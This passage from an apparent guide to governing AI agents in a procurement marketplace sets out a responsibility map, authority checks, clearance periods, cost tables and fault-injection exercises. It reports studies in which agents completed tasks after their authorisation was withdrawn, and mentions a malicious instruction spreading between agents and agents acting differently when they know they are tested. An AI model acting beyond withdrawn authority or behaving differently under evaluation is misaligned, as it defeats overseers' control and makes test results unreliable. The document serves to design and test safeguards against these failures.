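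Nine cells are partial, three are empty and none is full. The buyer could fill one of the empty cells by itself, using software that checks outgoing messages for customers' details. No party on the map could fill the other two.

The model developer and the payment provider don't appear in any cell. The developer could cut off the buyer's access to the model, but it doesn't know the buyer's spending limit and can't recognise the clinic's details as confidential. The payment provider sees an ordinary payment to a genuine seller.

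However, the buyer could ask the payment provider to refuse any single payment above $10,000. That limit would have stopped the payment for the servers, but not the agreement to buy them. The manager would also have had to keep two limits up to date instead of one.

### Adding three measures

Suppose the operator now introduces three measures. The marketplace checks an agent's authority every time the agent commits to a deal. Either company can cancel within 24 hours, during which the payment provider holds the money and the seller holds the goods. All participants add signed records to a shared log.

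The marketplace has to make the first check itself, because telling agents to do it isn't enough. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested agents based on five models, with instructions that stated the authorisation rule. When the authorisation changed without notice, agents on all five models usually finished the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by agents using GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by those using Qwen and Gemma.

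Checks by the service that carried out the action worked much better. In one set of coding tasks, an ordinary publishing service published all 12 releases after their approval had been withdrawn, while a service with the check published none. In most of the blocked cases, the agents then published to a test site, which their instructions allowed as a fallback. A procurement agent could respond to a refusal by ordering fewer servers. The check added less than a millisecond on average, so the main effort would be building it.

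The check must also confirm that the live approval is for the current quote. Suppose the manager approves a seller's first quote, the seller revises it, and she approves the second quote but then withdraws that approval. If the marketplace checks separately whether the agent has a live approval and whether the quote is current, both checks pass, even though the only live approval is for the first quote. To prevent this, the buyer's access system can issue a single-use approval for one exact deal, which the marketplace uses up as it records the deal.

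Several agents can still overspend a shared limit. If two of the buyer's agents each order $8,000 of servers at the same moment, both orders may pass because each is checked against the same available $10,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that tracks budgets across an agent's session, but the system's guarantee depends on approving actions one at a time.

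A person also should not have to approve every check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests start granting broad, lasting permission. The marketplace can check the limit in software and refer only unusual deals to the manager.

The second map assumes that all three measures work.

| Failure | Detect | Contain | Remediate |
|---|---|---|---|
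| Outdated limit | **Now full:** buyer. It gets an alert when the marketplace refuses a deal | **Now full:** buyer. Its current limit blocks the deal automatically | **Now full for 24 hours:** buyer. It can cancel without the seller's consent |
| Tacit price coordination | Still partial: operator. The log doesn't contain sellers' costs | Still partial: operator. It still might suspend honest sellers | Still none: the competitive price is still unknown |
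| Spreading malicious instruction | Still partial: operator. Reworded copies are still hard to find | Still partial: operator. The log helps it trace affected agents, but it can't clean them | Still partial: buyers can now cancel recent contracts themselves, but not older ones |
| Leaked customer data | Still none: a valid signature doesn't show that a message was allowed | Still partial: buyer. The seller still has the details | Still none: cancelling the deal doesn't erase the details |

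Three cells change from partial to full, all in the first row. The other nine, including the three empty ones, keep their ratings, although recovering from the malicious instruction becomes easier. The authority check doesn't stop the unwanted support contracts, because $900 is within the spending limit. Santos-Grueiro says that such a check can't protect information an agent has already disclosed.

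The first row would still need the clearance period even with a perfect authority check. If the manager hadn't noticed her typing mistake before the deal closed, the current limit would still have been $20,000 and the marketplace would have accepted the purchase. The clearance period would give her another day to notice.

### What the clearance period is worth

Suppose agents make 1,000 deals a month in the marketplace, and 0.5% of them exceed the buyer's intended limit by $10,000 each. Those five deals create $50,000 of excess spending a month. If the clearance period lets buyers catch 80% of them, it saves $40,000 and leaves $10,000 of excess spending. The saving is $40 for each of the 1,000 deals, so the clearance period is worthwhile only if a day's delay costs less than $40 per deal.

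The answer also depends on which other measures the operator has. For the next table, we assume that a day's delay costs $25 per deal. We also assume that the authority check costs $2,000 a month and stops 90% of the excess. The remaining 10% comes from limits that the manager entered wrongly, and the clearance period catches 80% of that too. Any deal that exceeds its limit by $10,000 must be worth more than $10,000, and we assume that 100 of the 1,000 deals are that large.

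| Measures | Excess left per month | Cost of measures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Clearance period for every deal | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Clearance period for large deals only | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| Authority check only | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Authority check, and clearance period for every deal | $1,000 | $27,000 | $28,000 |
| Authority check, and clearance period for large deals only | $1,000 | $4,500 | $5,500 |

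Holding every deal for a one-day clearance period looks like a good investment when it is the only measure. Once the authority check is in place, it costs $25,000 and saves another $4,000. Holding only the large deals saves the same $4,000 for $2,500.

These totals ignore the resale value of the extra servers that buyers receive. If buyers could resell those servers for 60% of the price, each mistake would cost $4,000 instead of $10,000. Without the authority check, a clearance period for every deal would then save $16,000 but cost $25,000. With the check, holding only the large deals would save $1,600 but cost $2,500, so the operator would do better with the check alone.

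The sellers may also object that a buyer's agent could order servers, use the clearance period to look for a lower price, and cancel if it found one. The seller would then have set stock aside for nothing. The operator could allow cancellation only for stated reasons, such as a wrong limit, or charge a small fee for cancelling.

### Deploy, restrict or decline

Whether an empty cell should keep an agent out of the marketplace depends on how much the buyer could lose and whether it could limit that loss by giving the agent less to do.

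The outdated limit is no longer a good reason to stay out of the marketplace, since the buyer can now block the purchase or cancel it. Price coordination still has an empty cell, but the buyer may be able to afford the loss. If it spends $110,000 a year there and coordination raises prices by 10%, it overpays by $10,000. An agent that saves $30,000 of staff time would still be worth using. The buyer could also get an outside quote for large purchases.

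The buyer can address the other two failures by restricting its agent. The buyer can stop the agent from ordering anything the manager didn't request, which would block the support contract. The buyer can also keep customers' files away from the agent and supply only a delivery address. The agent then can't leak the clinic's network plan, so it matters much less that nobody could undo such a leak.

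The overall decision is therefore to deploy a restricted agent. The decision would be different if the agent couldn't do its job without the confidential information. Suppose a customer needs unusual servers for a product it hasn't announced, and the servers' specifications would reveal what the product is. The buyer should keep the agent out of that purchase and have a person negotiate it under a confidentiality agreement.

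### Testing the map with the other companies

So far, the second map describes only what should happen. The companies can check it against what actually happens by running a joint exercise in a test copy of the marketplace, using the same agents and contact details as in real deals. Testers cause a failure on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes this as a standard way to evaluate resilience, because testers can control the failure and repeat it.

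In one run, the testers cut the spending limit during a negotiation and delay the message about the change. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can insert a delay at a chosen handoff between agents and label it in the record. In another run, the marketplace records a deal but the confirmation never arrives. The buyer's agent might then order the same servers again, because a retry can repeat an action whose outcome is unknown, as Zhou and Zhang point out.

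A third run tests the clearance period. The testers enter $20,000 instead of $10,000, so that the authority check lets the deal through and people have to catch it. The testers record how long each step takes.

| Step | Time assumed on the map | Time in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| An alert about the large purchase reaches the manager | 10 minutes | 3 hours |
| The manager cancels the deal | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
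| The operator passes the cancellation to the seller | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| The seller's warehouse stops the shipment | 30 minutes | 22 hours |
| **Total** | **1 hour** | **26 hours 20 minutes** |

The manager cancelled in time, but the servers left the warehouse when the 24 hours ended, more than two hours before the warehouse read the cancellation. The buyer's ability to remediate the outdated limit should therefore be marked partial again. Alerting the manager faster wouldn't be enough, because the warehouse reads cancellations only once a day, and the seller has to change that schedule.

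The exercise should also test every contact on the map, including at weekends. Messages to a security address may go unread for a day and a half, as OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal did. The testers should call each number, check that whoever answers has permission to act, and try the backup contact too.

A good response depends on accuracy as well as speed. *OpenSec* (2026) tested how AI agents respond to security incidents. GPT-5.2 took its first containment action after investigating 27% of an incident, while Sonnet 4.5 waited until it had seen 70% and raised the fewest false alarms. An exercise that timed only the first action would have ranked GPT-5.2 above Sonnet 4.5. The companies should therefore include runs without a fault in their exercises and count how often somebody stops a genuine deal.

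Fault-free runs also help to test the logs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 records from five multi-agent systems with ten types of fault, along with matching fault-free runs. The marketplace could do the same on a smaller scale by giving an investigator a mixture of faulty and normal records without saying which is which.

One successful exercise proves little, because agents can behave differently each time even from the same starting point. Testers would need about 600 runs without an over-limit deal to be 95% confident that such deals happen in less than 0.5% of runs. Software can repeat the agents' part that often, but the people involved can practise only a few times a year.

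Agents may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that it is in live use, keeping everything else the same. If its behaviour changes, the results of the exercise may not apply to real deals.

If the sellers refuse to take part, the buyer can test its agent against simulated sellers, such as copies of its own agent. This can show whether the authority check works, but it reveals little about how the real sellers' agents set prices or how quickly their warehouses read cancellations.

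### When to review it

The companies should review the map whenever a tool, vendor or counterparty changes, starting with the cells that the change could affect. If the developer replaces the buyer's model, the buyer should repeat its tests for malicious instructions and leaked data. If a seller moves to a new warehouse, the companies should measure again how long a cancellation takes. A fifth seller would add one message link with the buyer and four price links with the other sellers. The operator should then check whether its price monitoring still works.

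Regular reviews are useful even when nobody reports a change. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests when it has only a few competitors. Six months later it may face dozens that respond faster and use new strategies, though no single new competitor would have seemed important enough to prompt another test.

### Signs of a bad map

Some mistakes are visible before anyone runs an exercise:

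- **A named owner has no lever.** The map makes the purchasing manager responsible for cancelling deals, but only the accounts team has a login that allows it.
- **Two parties each rely on the other.** The buyer expects the operator to remove malicious instructions, while the operator's terms tell buyers to check incoming text themselves.
- **An ability has no time limit.** "The buyer can cancel" is true for 24 hours and false afterwards.
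- **A "full" entry has no test date.** Someone may have copied it from a contract or a supplier's brochure.
- **The only lever is too drastic to use.** The operator can stop a malicious instruction by closing the whole marketplace, but nobody has decided how serious the problem must be before it does so.
- **The response depends on the system that failed.** The companies plan to warn each other through the marketplace's own messages, which the operator may have to switch off to stop the instruction from spreading.
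- **No cell is empty.** This is possible for a simple deployment, but in a marketplace with competing sellers and confidential data it more likely means that somebody counted good intentions as abilities.

A map is more likely to contain these mistakes if one company filled it in alone. The buyer, the sellers and the operator can each fill in a copy separately and then compare them. If the buyer has written "operator" in a cell where the operator has written "buyer", neither is doing the job. They can then agree who will do it before an agent makes the next deal.
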